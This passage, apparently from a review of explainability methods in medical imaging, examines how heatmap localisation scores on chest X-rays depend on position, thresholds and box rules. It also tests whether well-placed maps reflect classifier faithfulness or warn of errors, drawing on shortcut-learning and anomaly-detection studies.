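Hit rates differ more between findings than between most methods, and an average does not show this. The table gives the hit rates that Gosai and colleagues compiled for eight findings on CheXlocalize. The Grad-CAM and radiologist figures come from the 2022 comparison, and the counts are the numbers of images given to GPT-5.

| Finding | Images | Random cell | Grad-CAM | GPT-5 | Radiologists |
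|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 175 | 16.0% | 90.3% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| Widened centre of the chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | 297 | 20.2% | 81.8% | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Consolidation | 35 | 10.4% | 73.8% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 120 | 8.6% | 50.7% | 40.0% | 71.8% |
| Atelectasis | 177 | 9.5% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 87.0% |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally white area) | 309 | 8.6% | 49.8% | 37.2% | 55.9% |
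| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 10 | 7.5% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 8.9% | 29.0% | 35.7% | 85.0% |

An enlarged heart is a single, large, compact target that lies in almost the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a method can locate it without examining the patient's image. GPT-4 scored 89.1% on this finding, better than GPT-5, by nearly always choosing a cell near the centre. MedGemma, when set to give its most probable answer, chose one of the same two cells in 96.7% of all cases, whatever the finding. Qiu found that a box of the predicted size at a fixed position located every enlarged heart in the NIH collection under the most lenient rule.

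The same contrast appears with different kinds of models. *XBench* (2025) tested models that learn by matching X-rays with text. On ChestX-ray14, one of them, MAVL, had a hit rate of 52.7% for enlarged hearts and 7.6% for nodules. *RadPRISM* (2026), which presents a model trained on radiology reports, gives an IoU on CheXlocalize of 0.455 for enlarged hearts but 0.034 for collapsed lungs. In VinDr-CXR, the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues placed its heatmap's peak correctly in only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, which appears as a thin band along the edge of the lung.

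Low scores have different causes for different findings. For opacity and consolidation, the benchmark radiologists hit the reference region only about half the time, so much of the error may come from disagreement over what to mark. That explanation doesn't fit collapsed lungs and lung lesions, because the radiologists pointed to nearly all of them correctly. A collapsed lung often appears as a narrow strip near the ribs where the normal lung texture is missing, and a nodule may fill less than one cell of the heatmap's grid. The counts are small, but the much larger set of NIH boxes gave similarly poor results for nodules.

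Radiologists don't need a heatmap to find the heart, but they do overlook small lung lesions. A well-placed mark could help most with these lesions, which the maps locate least accurately.

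## How position and scoring rules affect localisation scores

An average localisation score mixes findings that a program can locate without examining the patient's X-ray, such as enlarged hearts, with findings whose position varies. The score also depends on the rules for turning a heatmap into a box, and many papers don't report those rules. Researchers working with everyday photographs had documented both problems by 2020.

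### Vanishing progress on everyday photographs

Weakly supervised localisation means training a classifier on whole-image labels and using its heatmap to find the object. CAM was the early standard, and later methods reported large gains over it. On a well-known set of bird photographs, published accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) retested CAM and five later methods on three collections of photographs, with three types of network. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. On two collections, they counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, and scored each method at its best heatmap threshold. On the third, which had masks, they measured pixel average precision.

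CAM averaged 63.8%. Later methods averaged between 62.7% and 64.0%, so almost none of the reported progress remained. A blob at the centre of every photograph, which requires no training and doesn't depend on the image's content, averaged 52.3%. On the bird photographs, about two thirds of the random settings gave worse results than the centred blob.

Part of the apparent progress came from thresholds. Some later methods spread the heat over more of the object, which changes the box at a fixed threshold. When each method used its own best threshold, the boxes fitted about equally well. A longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), lists the thresholding rules in earlier papers. CAM kept pixels with at least 20% of the map's maximum, another method used 15%, and one paper did not discuss its threshold. Some programs only divided the map by its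 maximum, while others subtracted the minimum first. On a map with values from 2 to 10, a 20% threshold keeps the whole image if the program only divides, but only pixels with values of 3.6 or more if it subtracts first.

Some researchers had also chosen their settings by checking results on the test images, so boxes had guided the design of methods that supposedly learned without them. Access to boxes helps a lot. When Choe and colleagues trained a simple model directly on the few annotated images, it averaged 75.7%. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM located about 70% of the birds when settings were chosen using true boxes, but only about 30% when they were chosen using classification accuracy. A hospital with no annotated images would have to rely on classification accuracy or copy settings from elsewhere.

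A better threshold can't fix a map whose evidence lies outside the object. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. If a patch of water makes "duck" 60% likely and a patch showing a duck's feet makes it only 40% likely, any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. The chest drain beside a collapsed lung poses the same problem.

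### Moving the model's own box

Qiu brought the idea of the centred blob to chest X-rays in October 2026, with a stricter control called a position null. It keeps the size of the model's box and changes only where the box sits:

1. Draw a box from the heatmap in the usual way and check whether it overlaps the annotation enough.
2. Make three copies of the box with the same width and height. Shift one, put one at a random position and put one at the centre of the image.
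3. Score each kind of copy on all the annotations for a finding, and keep the kind that scores highest. This is the position null for that finding.
4. Compare the model's boxes with the null, one annotation at a time.

Because the boxes are the same size, any difference in their scores comes from position. The statistical test uses only the annotations on which one box succeeds and the other fails. Qiu trained each classifier three times and counted a finding as a win only if the model's boxes were significantly better in all three runs, after correcting for testing several findings.

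Qiu knew of no earlier chest X-ray study with a control like the position null, but the fixed average map used by Arun and colleagues served a similar purpose. That map was based on regions experts had marked on other images, whereas the position null uses the model's own box. Arun and colleagues also tested maps from networks with random weights. For two of the eight attribution methods, these maps matched the pneumonia boxes better than the trained network's maps did.

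The table gives Qiu's results for one type of network, DenseNet-121. A box passes if at least 10% of its area lies inside the annotation. The percentages are averages over findings.

| Collection | Map | Model's boxes | Position null | Findings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | CAM | 49.0% | 39.2% | 2 of 7 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Grad-CAM | 54.7% | 40.6% | 3 of 7 |
| CheXlocalize | CAM | 65.3% | 60.6% | 2 of 8 |
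| CheXlocalize | Grad-CAM | 59.8% | 60.6% | 2 of 8 |

On ChestX-ray14, CAM's boxes kept about four fifths of their score when they were moved away from the places the heatmap indicated. Across three types of network and two measures of overlap, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the null on two to four of seven findings. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's average was 0.9 points below its null, which is less than the variation between training runs (1.6 points), so its positions were on average about as good as the null's.

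ChestX-ray14 has boxes for eight findings, but Qiu left enlarged hearts out of the count because the null for CAM located every one of them. Without them, CAM's average falls from 49.0% to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues reported 99% for enlarged hearts using the same measure and cutoff, but this is therefore weak evidence that their heatmaps responded to the individual patient. In *XBench*, the best model's hit rate on this collection was 99.3% for enlarged hearts and 24.1% for nodules. The nodule rate is a better measure of whether the model can find something whose position varies.

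A map with a low score can still contain real information about position. Grad-CAM located only 13.1% of the nodules. But in each training run, its box located seven to ten nodules that the null missed, and the null located none that the box missed. If the two were equally good, seven such differences would all favour the same one only once in 64 tries. A map can also be worse than no positional information. Qiu's anomaly map from a network pretrained on natural images averaged 14.1%, and moving its boxes to the centre of each X-ray would have raised that to 36.2%.

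The counts of two to four findings are minimums, because each finding has so few boxes that the test can miss a modest advantage. Choosing the best of three copies after seeing their scores makes a win even less likely. In simulations with no real advantage, wins occurred about 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% when the copy was chosen in advance. CAM's position may therefore still be informative on the findings where it did not win, but the results show that the average score greatly overstates how much the heatmap contributed.

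### Radiologists on the same test

Qiu tested whether radiologists could beat the position null, because if nobody could, a heatmap's failure to beat it would be little evidence about heatmaps. Of the two sets of regions in CheXlocalize, Qiu treated the one drawn by a group of three radiologists as predictions and the one drawn by a separate pair as annotations.

With an IoU cutoff of 0.1, the radiologists beat their null on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the groups, so that the pair's regions became the predictions, the count fell to four. Other choices of overlap measure and box rule gave four or five. Under the corresponding rules, CAM and Grad-CAM beat their null on two or three findings. People can therefore pass this test more often than the maps do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

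The swap matters because the group of three drew smaller regions. A small box moved to another part of the chest will usually miss the annotation, which makes the null easy to beat, whereas a large box may still overlap it. The comparison also slightly favours the radiologists, because Qiu included only the 1,294 cases in which both groups had marked the finding. This excluded 37 that only the pair had marked, while the heatmaps were scored against all the annotations.

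Box size affects comparisons between methods in the same way. A method that draws small boxes is compared with a weaker null, so it can beat the null by a larger margin. Qiu therefore compares methods by the number of findings on which they beat the null, instead of by the margin.

### How the threshold changes the box

A threshold determines how much of the heatmap goes into the box. A predicted box P with r times the area of the annotation A cannot have an IoU above 1/r, because the two share at most the area of A and together cover at least the area of P:

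IoU = |P ∩ A| ÷ |P ∪ A| ≤ |A| ÷ |P| = 1/r

At a threshold of 0.5, CAM's median box on ChestX-ray14 was 5.92 times the size of the annotation, so its IoU could not exceed 1 ÷ 5.92, or 0.17. Even if perfectly centred, such a box can pass a cutoff of 0.1 but not one of 0.25. The table shows the results when Qiu raised the threshold on the same heatmaps. The last three columns give the share of all 984 boxes that reached each IoU cutoff.

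| Map | Threshold | Median box ÷ annotation | Highest possible IoU at that ratio | IoU ≥ 0.1 | IoU ≥ 0.25 | IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.17 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 58.6% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.36 | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |

When both methods use a threshold of 0.5, Grad-CAM scores about four points higher than CAM at the loosest cutoff. With a threshold of 0.75, CAM scores higher than both versions of Grad-CAM. Tuning the threshold for only one method could therefore make either one the winner in a paper's results.

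The higher threshold improves accuracy at the loose cutoffs but lowers it at 0.5. A box 5.92 times too large can't reach an IoU of 0.5, but that ratio is a median, and some boxes fit closely enough to pass. Those were presumably for large findings such as enlarged hearts, which a smaller box would no longer cover.

*XBench* found similar effects in seven models that match X-rays with text. Replacing the fixed threshold of 0.5 with the best one raised the Dice score by 0.4 points for one model and by 11.8 for another. The paper recommends reporting both scores. The score at the best threshold is likely to be too high if researchers choose that threshold using the same annotations they use for the final score.

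### How the choice of box can undo a gain

Qiu found how much the box rule matters while developing a method called PACE (population anomaly and class evidence). PACE needs no additional training. It rescales a CAM and the position-by-position anomaly map of the same X-ray, then multiplies them. If one region scores 0.9 on the CAM but 0.2 on the anomaly map, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7, their products are 0.18 and 0.42. The second region, which has both kinds of evidence, is therefore brighter in the combined map.

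On ChestX-ray14, 63.6% of PACE's boxes reached an IoU of 0.1 when each box was drawn around the largest connected patch at a threshold of 0.5. PACE also beat its position null on five or six of the seven findings with DenseNet-121, depending on the overlap measure. Part of its advantage came from its smaller boxes. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds so that all three methods' boxes had about the same median size, PACE's lead fell from 10.8 points to 5.0 over CAM and from 6.7 to 5.8 over Grad-CAM.

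Another method's whole gain came from box size. Qiu multiplied each CAM by the average CAM of all training images labelled with the same finding, and the combined map scored 4.9 points higher than CAM. With boxes of about equal size, it scored 1.4 points lower than CAM, which was not a significant difference.

PACE's remaining lead depended on which patch the box enclosed. The table gives the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 under three rules, all at a threshold of 0.5.

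| Box drawn around | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest patch | 52.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| The patch with the highest point | 52.2% | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| All patches together | 50.7% | 55.7% | 44.0% |

CAM and Grad-CAM usually produce one broad patch, so it hardly matters whether the scoring rule draws a box around all the patches or only the largest. Multiplying two maps leaves several separate patches. PACE's median box around all the patches was 4.74 times as large as its box around the largest one, compared with 1.31 times for CAM. Across 13 kinds of map, those with more widely separated patches were also more sensitive to the rule (a rank correlation of 0.90). Many of the 13 share the same CAM or anomaly map, so they are not 13 independent tests.

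A box around the hottest patch in PACE's heatmap reached even the loosest cutoff in only 42% of cases, so that patch would often be a poor place for a person to start looking. A benchmark that uses the largest patch does not reveal this problem.

PACE was also sensitive to its threshold. On half of the annotated X-rays, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 cut accuracy from 62.0% to 40.7%. Many boxes grew when the threshold rose, probably because a different patch had become the largest. When Qiu applied PACE to CheXlocalize with the same settings, it scored 4.2 points higher than Grad-CAM but 5.6 points lower than CAM. PACE also follows the classifier's evidence less closely than either method.

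### How far to trust these results

Qiu chose PACE's pretrained network, combination rule, threshold and box rule using the same 984 boxes that supplied the study's main scores. As a check, Qiu split the patients in half and repeated the selection on one half. The same settings scored best, and on the other half PACE led CAM by 12.9 points and Grad-CAM by 8.6. But Qiu had already seen results for all the boxes, so the check shows only that the choice was stable.

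The position-null results for CAM and Grad-CAM are less likely to have this problem because both methods are much older than the study. But the results still depend on the usual threshold of 0.5, which was not the best setting for either method at loose cutoffs, so the number of findings on which each method wins could change at another threshold.

### What a comparable score requires

Qiu lists several details that a chest X-ray paper needs to state, and the work on everyday photographs supports most of them. For another team to compare its own score with a published one, the paper should give:

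- the exact test images and annotations, since published counts of the NIH boxes differ;
- the formula for rescaling the map, the threshold, and how the researchers chose it;
- the rule for drawing the box and the typical size of the box relative to the annotation;
- the overlap measure, the cutoff, and whether the average is over boxes or over findings;
- the score for each finding beside its position null;
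- which annotations the researchers used to choose settings, and whether the final score uses the same ones.

Where masks are available, Choe and colleagues recommend pixel average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold or a box rule. For boxes, they later recommended averaging accuracy over IoU cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and matching all predicted boxes with all annotated ones instead of assuming that the largest patch is the right one. Neither measure removes the advantage of a predictable position, so the null is still necessary. The null requires no new annotations or retraining, because a program only has to move boxes it has already drawn.

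## Whether a well-placed heatmap shows what the model used or when it is wrong

A heatmap that beats its position null responds to something in the individual image, but the benchmark compares it only with the region an expert marked. Researchers have tested two further assumptions that people who rely on heatmaps usually make: that the classifier's output depends on the highlighted region, and that an odd-looking map is a sign of a wrong output.

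### Shortcuts

Classifiers can score well by relying on shortcuts instead of the disease or defect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that medical classifiers have used: the hospital that took the image, the maker of the MRI scanner, surgeons' marks on skin, chest drains, and the left and right markers on X-rays. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) adds the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a test in which some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well when the lungs were covered, so they must have relied on something else.

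Shortcuts are hard to notice because they give right answers on ordinary test images. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined older NIH chest X-rays, all without COVID-19, with a newer public collection that included infected and uninfected patients. Their classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the uninfected patients in the newer collection as infected. The pretrained network behind the classifier treated infected patients' X-rays as similar partly because of text printed on them.

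A faithful heatmap of such a classifier would highlight the text and miss the lesion, as in the earlier example of the chest drain.

A map can also cover the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. This can happen because the method for drawing the map is unfaithful or, even with a faithful method, because the shortcut has no location of its own. A scanner's contrast or noise, for example, is present in every part of the image, including the lesion. The map can then show that the classifier used the pixels there, but not whether it used the lesion's shape or the scanner's noise. People may be unable to see such a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could see no sign of it.

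Heatmaps are best at revealing shortcuts that are small, visible and always in the same place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes an experiment that put a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the corner of the training photographs of cars. The classifier was 98% accurate on test images with the square and 63% accurate on images without it. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the corner on every image with the square and on 92% of the images without it, so anyone who looked at a few of these maps would suspect a problem.

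### Deletion and insertion

Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier uses. The usual tests of faithfulness therefore change the image in the order the heatmap suggests and record how the output responds. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from the highest-valued to the lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If p(q) is the probability after a share q of the pixels has been removed or restored, the score in either test is the area under the curve:

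area = ∫ p(q) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1

A faithful map should have a small deletion area, because removing the important pixels first makes the probability drop early. It should also have a large insertion area, because adding those pixels first makes the probability rise early.

For example, suppose a classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 when a hospital's metal token is visible in the X-ray and 0.1 when it is not. The token is in one quarter of the image and the pneumonia is in another. If quarters are deleted or inserted one at a time and straight lines join the steps, a map that ranks the token's quarter first has a deletion area of 0.2 and an insertion area of 0.8. A map that ranks the pneumonia first and the token last has a deletion area of 0.8 and an insertion area of 0.2, but it would do better on a localisation benchmark because it marks the pneumonia.

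As with occlusion maps, however, the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, including zeros, average values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could favour one method by choosing the replacement.

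They also proved that the problem arises for the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 5, and another has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. The pixels contribute 0.5 and 0.9 to the score, so setting the second to zero changes the score more. But adding noise that averages 0.5 shifts the score, on average, by 2.5 through the first pixel and by only 0.5 through the second. The two tests rank the pixels in opposite order, and both rankings are correct because "important" means something different in each test.

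Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training images. The test starts from an image with almost nothing in it, and networks often predicted some class confidently even when every pixel was a replacement value. Picard and colleagues found that replacements which removed information well also made the image more unnatural, and that filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model did not solve the problem. They propose computing a separate replacement image for each network, chosen so that the network's last internal features are close to zero.

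A high score also shows less than the word "faithful" suggests. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion area shows that the restored pixels are sufficient for a confident output along that sequence of images. Other pixels might have been sufficient too. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, so a good score for such maps partly reflects how well the training worked.

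Attribution maps still have some value despite these weaknesses. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) cites tests on photographs of objects in which several methods beat a random ranking of pixels, although its own results for detectors of AI-generated images were negative. Deletion and insertion tests can show when a map is no better than random, but they are less reliable for choosing between two reasonable maps.

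### Randomising the network

The weight-randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap for the same image changes. XRAI failed this test in experiments by Arun and colleagues. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which some maps stayed almost the same after randomisation, which suggests that they traced edges in the image instead of explaining the classifier.

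Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on 200 NIH X-rays. After they randomised the final stage of each network, the new Grad-CAM maps had an average rank correlation with the old ones of 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the vision transformer, so both networks' maps passed.

Failing this test is a serious defect, but passing it shows only that the network affects the map, not that the map describes the network correctly. If every Grad-CAM map were turned upside down, the maps would still depend on the trained weights and so would still pass, although they would highlight the wrong half of the image.

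### Better localisation without better faithfulness

If localisation were a good stand-in for faithfulness, we would expect training that improved one to improve the other. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tested this in October 2026 on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. One network was trained normally. The other was also trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping or cropping an image would flip or crop its map in the same way. Neither network was given the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

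| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | Higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The region-removal test, also called iterative removal of features, works like the deletion test but removes whole regions, here 70 per image. Both localisation measures improved clearly, but results on the three faithfulness tests were mixed: one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same.

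The deletion area rose by 0.05 with consistency training, but its standard deviation across the five splits was 0.07 and the experiment used one random seed, so the rise isn't evidence that consistency training makes maps less faithful. The two sets of maps also came from different networks. If one network's output is more sensitive to missing pixels of any kind, its deletion area will be smaller however good its maps are.

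The results for pituitary tumours show how difficult the tests are to interpret. The ordinary network classified about 95% of these tumours correctly, but only 7% of its maps peaked inside the tumour. Its deletion area was low, at 0.07, which suggests that the maps highlighted something important outside the tumour. But its insertion area was also low, at 0.43, so the probability of a pituitary tumour may have dropped sharply when almost any part of the image was missing.

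Classifiers may use evidence outside the tumour in this collection, since they can name the tumour type without any information about the tumour. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* proposes that radiologists chose which slice of each scan to include, and that their choice gave away the type. A heatmap could not highlight this shortcut, because it is a property of the whole slice.

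Qiu found a clearer conflict between localisation and faithfulness in chest X-rays. PACE, which combines a CAM and an anomaly map, overlapped best with radiologists' boxes at loose cutoffs under the usual box rule. To test faithfulness, Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with the image's average grey, and recorded how much the class score changed. The table gives the rank correlation between those changes and each heatmap.

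| Collection and network | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, DenseNet-121 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ChestX-ray14, ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ChestX-ray14, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| CheXlocalize | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.139 |

PACE was the least faithful in every row, and on ChestX-ray14 in every training run. This is because half of its information comes from a network that plays no part in the classifier's decision. Qiu concludes that PACE is a way to find the lesion and that anyone who wants to know why the classifier flagged it should use the CAM.

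Even the CAM's correlations are low, perhaps partly because this test has the same weaknesses as an occlusion map. The deletion test did not rank the three methods consistently. PACE came last on two networks but beat Grad-CAM on the third.

### When a better map does not mean a better classifier

If a wrong-looking map meant that a classifier had learned a shortcut, training that stopped it from using the shortcut should also correct the map. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* by planting shortcuts in chest X-rays. In one experiment, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from one direction (front or back), and the pattern was reversed in the test set. A classifier that had learned the direction instead of the disease would do worse than chance.

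Several methods use radiologists' boxes during training. GradMask penalises the network when pixels outside the box influence the output. ActDiff scrambles everything outside the box and penalises the network if its internal features change.

| Training | AUROC on the reversed test set | IoU of gradient map and box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

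GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the most accurate classifier, even though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. A hospital that chose between the two by their maps would therefore have picked the worse classifier.

Better maps did go with better classification in artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. In a task about enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff both improved the maps and slightly improved the classifier. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data. The poor ActDiff maps might also be unfaithful maps of a good classifier, but they would still have misled the person looking at them.

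### Shortcuts in industrial anomaly detectors

A factory detector trained only on sound parts has no defect labels, so it can't learn to associate a particular mark with a defect. It can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. This is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) tested three older kinds of detector on MVTec AD and used a separate calculation to trace each anomaly score back to individual pixels.

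A reconstruction-based detector had an image AUROC of 95.0% on bottles. For one bottle with a large contamination in the centre, its anomaly score came mostly from fine details near the rim, which it reproduced poorly. Another detector reached 92.4% on zippers, but its anomaly score depended mainly on the border between the fabric and the white background, even when the defect was an opening in the zipper. On wood, a third detector responded more to the grain than to the small holes.

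They measured the mismatch by subtracting the similarity between the pixel map and the expert's mask from the AUROC. For the zippers the difference was 74.9 points, which implies a similarity of only 17.5%. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the two measures are on different scales and a correct but blurry map would also have a low similarity, so the individual examples are better evidence than the score.

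Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) examined a simple detector that compares each photograph's pixels with those of sound parts. On the five MVTec AD products they selected, its maps lay mostly on the real defects, with some contribution from the background. These maps would look satisfactory on a localisation benchmark. But when they separated coarse patterns from fine ones, they found that the background contribution came mostly from very fine detail, much of it irrelevant to the product.

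They then replaced the crude method used to shrink the photographs with one that smooths the result. The images improved, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the new method removed fine detail that had helped push defective parts over the threshold. PatchCore's F1 also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. After the team blurred the input images and refitted the detectors, PatchCore scored 0.97 with the old resizing and 0.96 with the new.

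PatchCore's heatmap could not have revealed this. The map is faithful in that it and the image score come from the same distances, but a highlighted patch doesn't show whether a crack or fine noise in the same place produced the distance. An inspector could see well-placed highlights for months without any warning that a software update would make the detector miss more defects.

### Can an odd-looking map warn of an error?

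Even if a heatmap doesn't explain how a classifier reached its verdict, it might still warn a reader that the verdict is wrong, provided that maps for wrong verdicts tend to highlight implausible places. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 for a hospital using a classifier trained elsewhere, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

A convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer were trained on NIH X-rays, then tested on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

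To measure how plausible a map looked, they computed its anatomical enrichment. A program outlined the chest region R, containing the lungs and heart with a small margin, on each X-ray. The formula compares the share of the map inside R with the share of the image that R covers:

E = (sum of map values inside R ÷ sum of all map values) ÷ (area of R ÷ area of the image)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1, and one that mostly highlights the corners or shoulders has an E below 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

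The rival signal was the classifier's own confidence, measured by the decision margin. For an output probability p and a threshold t, this is

m = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln[t ÷ (1 − t)]

A flagged finding has a positive margin, which can be calculated without a heatmap. With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.8 gives a margin of 2.2 in log-odds, while a probability of 0.35 gives only 0.2.

Chapagai and colleagues then measured how well each signal separated correct flags from false alarms. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false alarm. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used the margin and the agreement between the outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted this detector on NIH patients who were not included in the results.

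| Network | Site | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Vision transformer | NIH | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Vision transformer | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Vision transformer | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone performed close to chance everywhere except in Hanoi with DenseNet-121. The margin performed modestly but more reliably, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.69. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, adding enrichment to the detector fitted at the NIH would yield a gain of at most 0.011.

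The practical difference was clearest in Hanoi, where 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing flags by enrichment slightly raised the share of false alarms, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

#### Why the relation reversed

In Hanoi, enrichment contained some information about DenseNet-121's errors, but adding it made the error detector worse because the relation between enrichment and errors was the reverse of that at the NIH. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. Refitting the detector in Hanoi made the weight positive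 (+0.348), but the improvement was still too small to distinguish from zero.

LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the shift was not specific to Grad-CAM. The vision transformer showed no such reversal.

The mix of findings probably explains much of this. Suppose flags for enlarged hearts usually have concentrated maps and flags for scarring usually have diffuse ones. If the heart flags are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, concentration will appear to predict errors at the first and correct answers at the second, even if it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. Consistent with this, when Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet-121's enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons, and the transformer's in none of 23. The margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

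Label errors may also have contributed. Some of the apparent false alarms at the NIH were probably real findings missing from the labels mined from reports, and the heatmaps probably marked those findings. The Hanoi labels had fewer errors.

#### Changes across a whole hospital, and missed findings

A hospital could instead monitor the average map, but a change in how concentrated it is does not reliably show whether the classifier has become more or less accurate. DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. Yet over the ten findings that could be tested in Hanoi, the network ranked patients better there than at the NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 compared with 0.829. The cleaner labels may account for some of that improvement. The transformer's maps became more concentrated at Stanford, where it ranked patients worse than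 at the NIH.

Lesions that DenseNet-121 missed had more plausible heatmaps, as measured by enrichment, than X-rays it correctly cleared, which is the opposite of what people would expect. Enrichment's AUROCs for these errors were 0.22 to 0.35, where 0.5 means no relation. Most of the missed lesions were near misses, with real evidence that was too weak to reach the threshold, and the margin already identified them.

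Enrichment did help with missed findings when the error detector was refitted with local labels, by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. This analysis was exploratory, and refitting requires a hospital to label its own cases first. Chapagai and colleagues think those labels would be better used to reset the thresholds.

### What a trained reader might still notice

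A radiologist sees much more in a heatmap than its enrichment, which doesn't distinguish the left lung from the right, or the top of the lung from the bottom. If a map for fluid around the lungs peaked near the collarbone of an upright patient, a radiologist might well be suspicious, but its enrichment could be normal. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so hardly any of its maps looked odd by this measure. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a map on the chest should not reassure anyone than that no map can give a useful warning.

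However, closer reading may not solve the problem, because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease. If a classifier mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule, the map will highlight a small round spot over the lung, just as it should for a real nodule. The radiologist may recognise the mistake from the X-ray, but not from the map.

A classifier can also be right when its map looks odd. In the textbook experiment with the white square, the map almost always highlighted the corner, both on the images where the classifier was 98% accurate and on those where it was 63% accurate. The highlight was a good reason to distrust the classifier in general, but it did little to help tell which of its answers were wrong.

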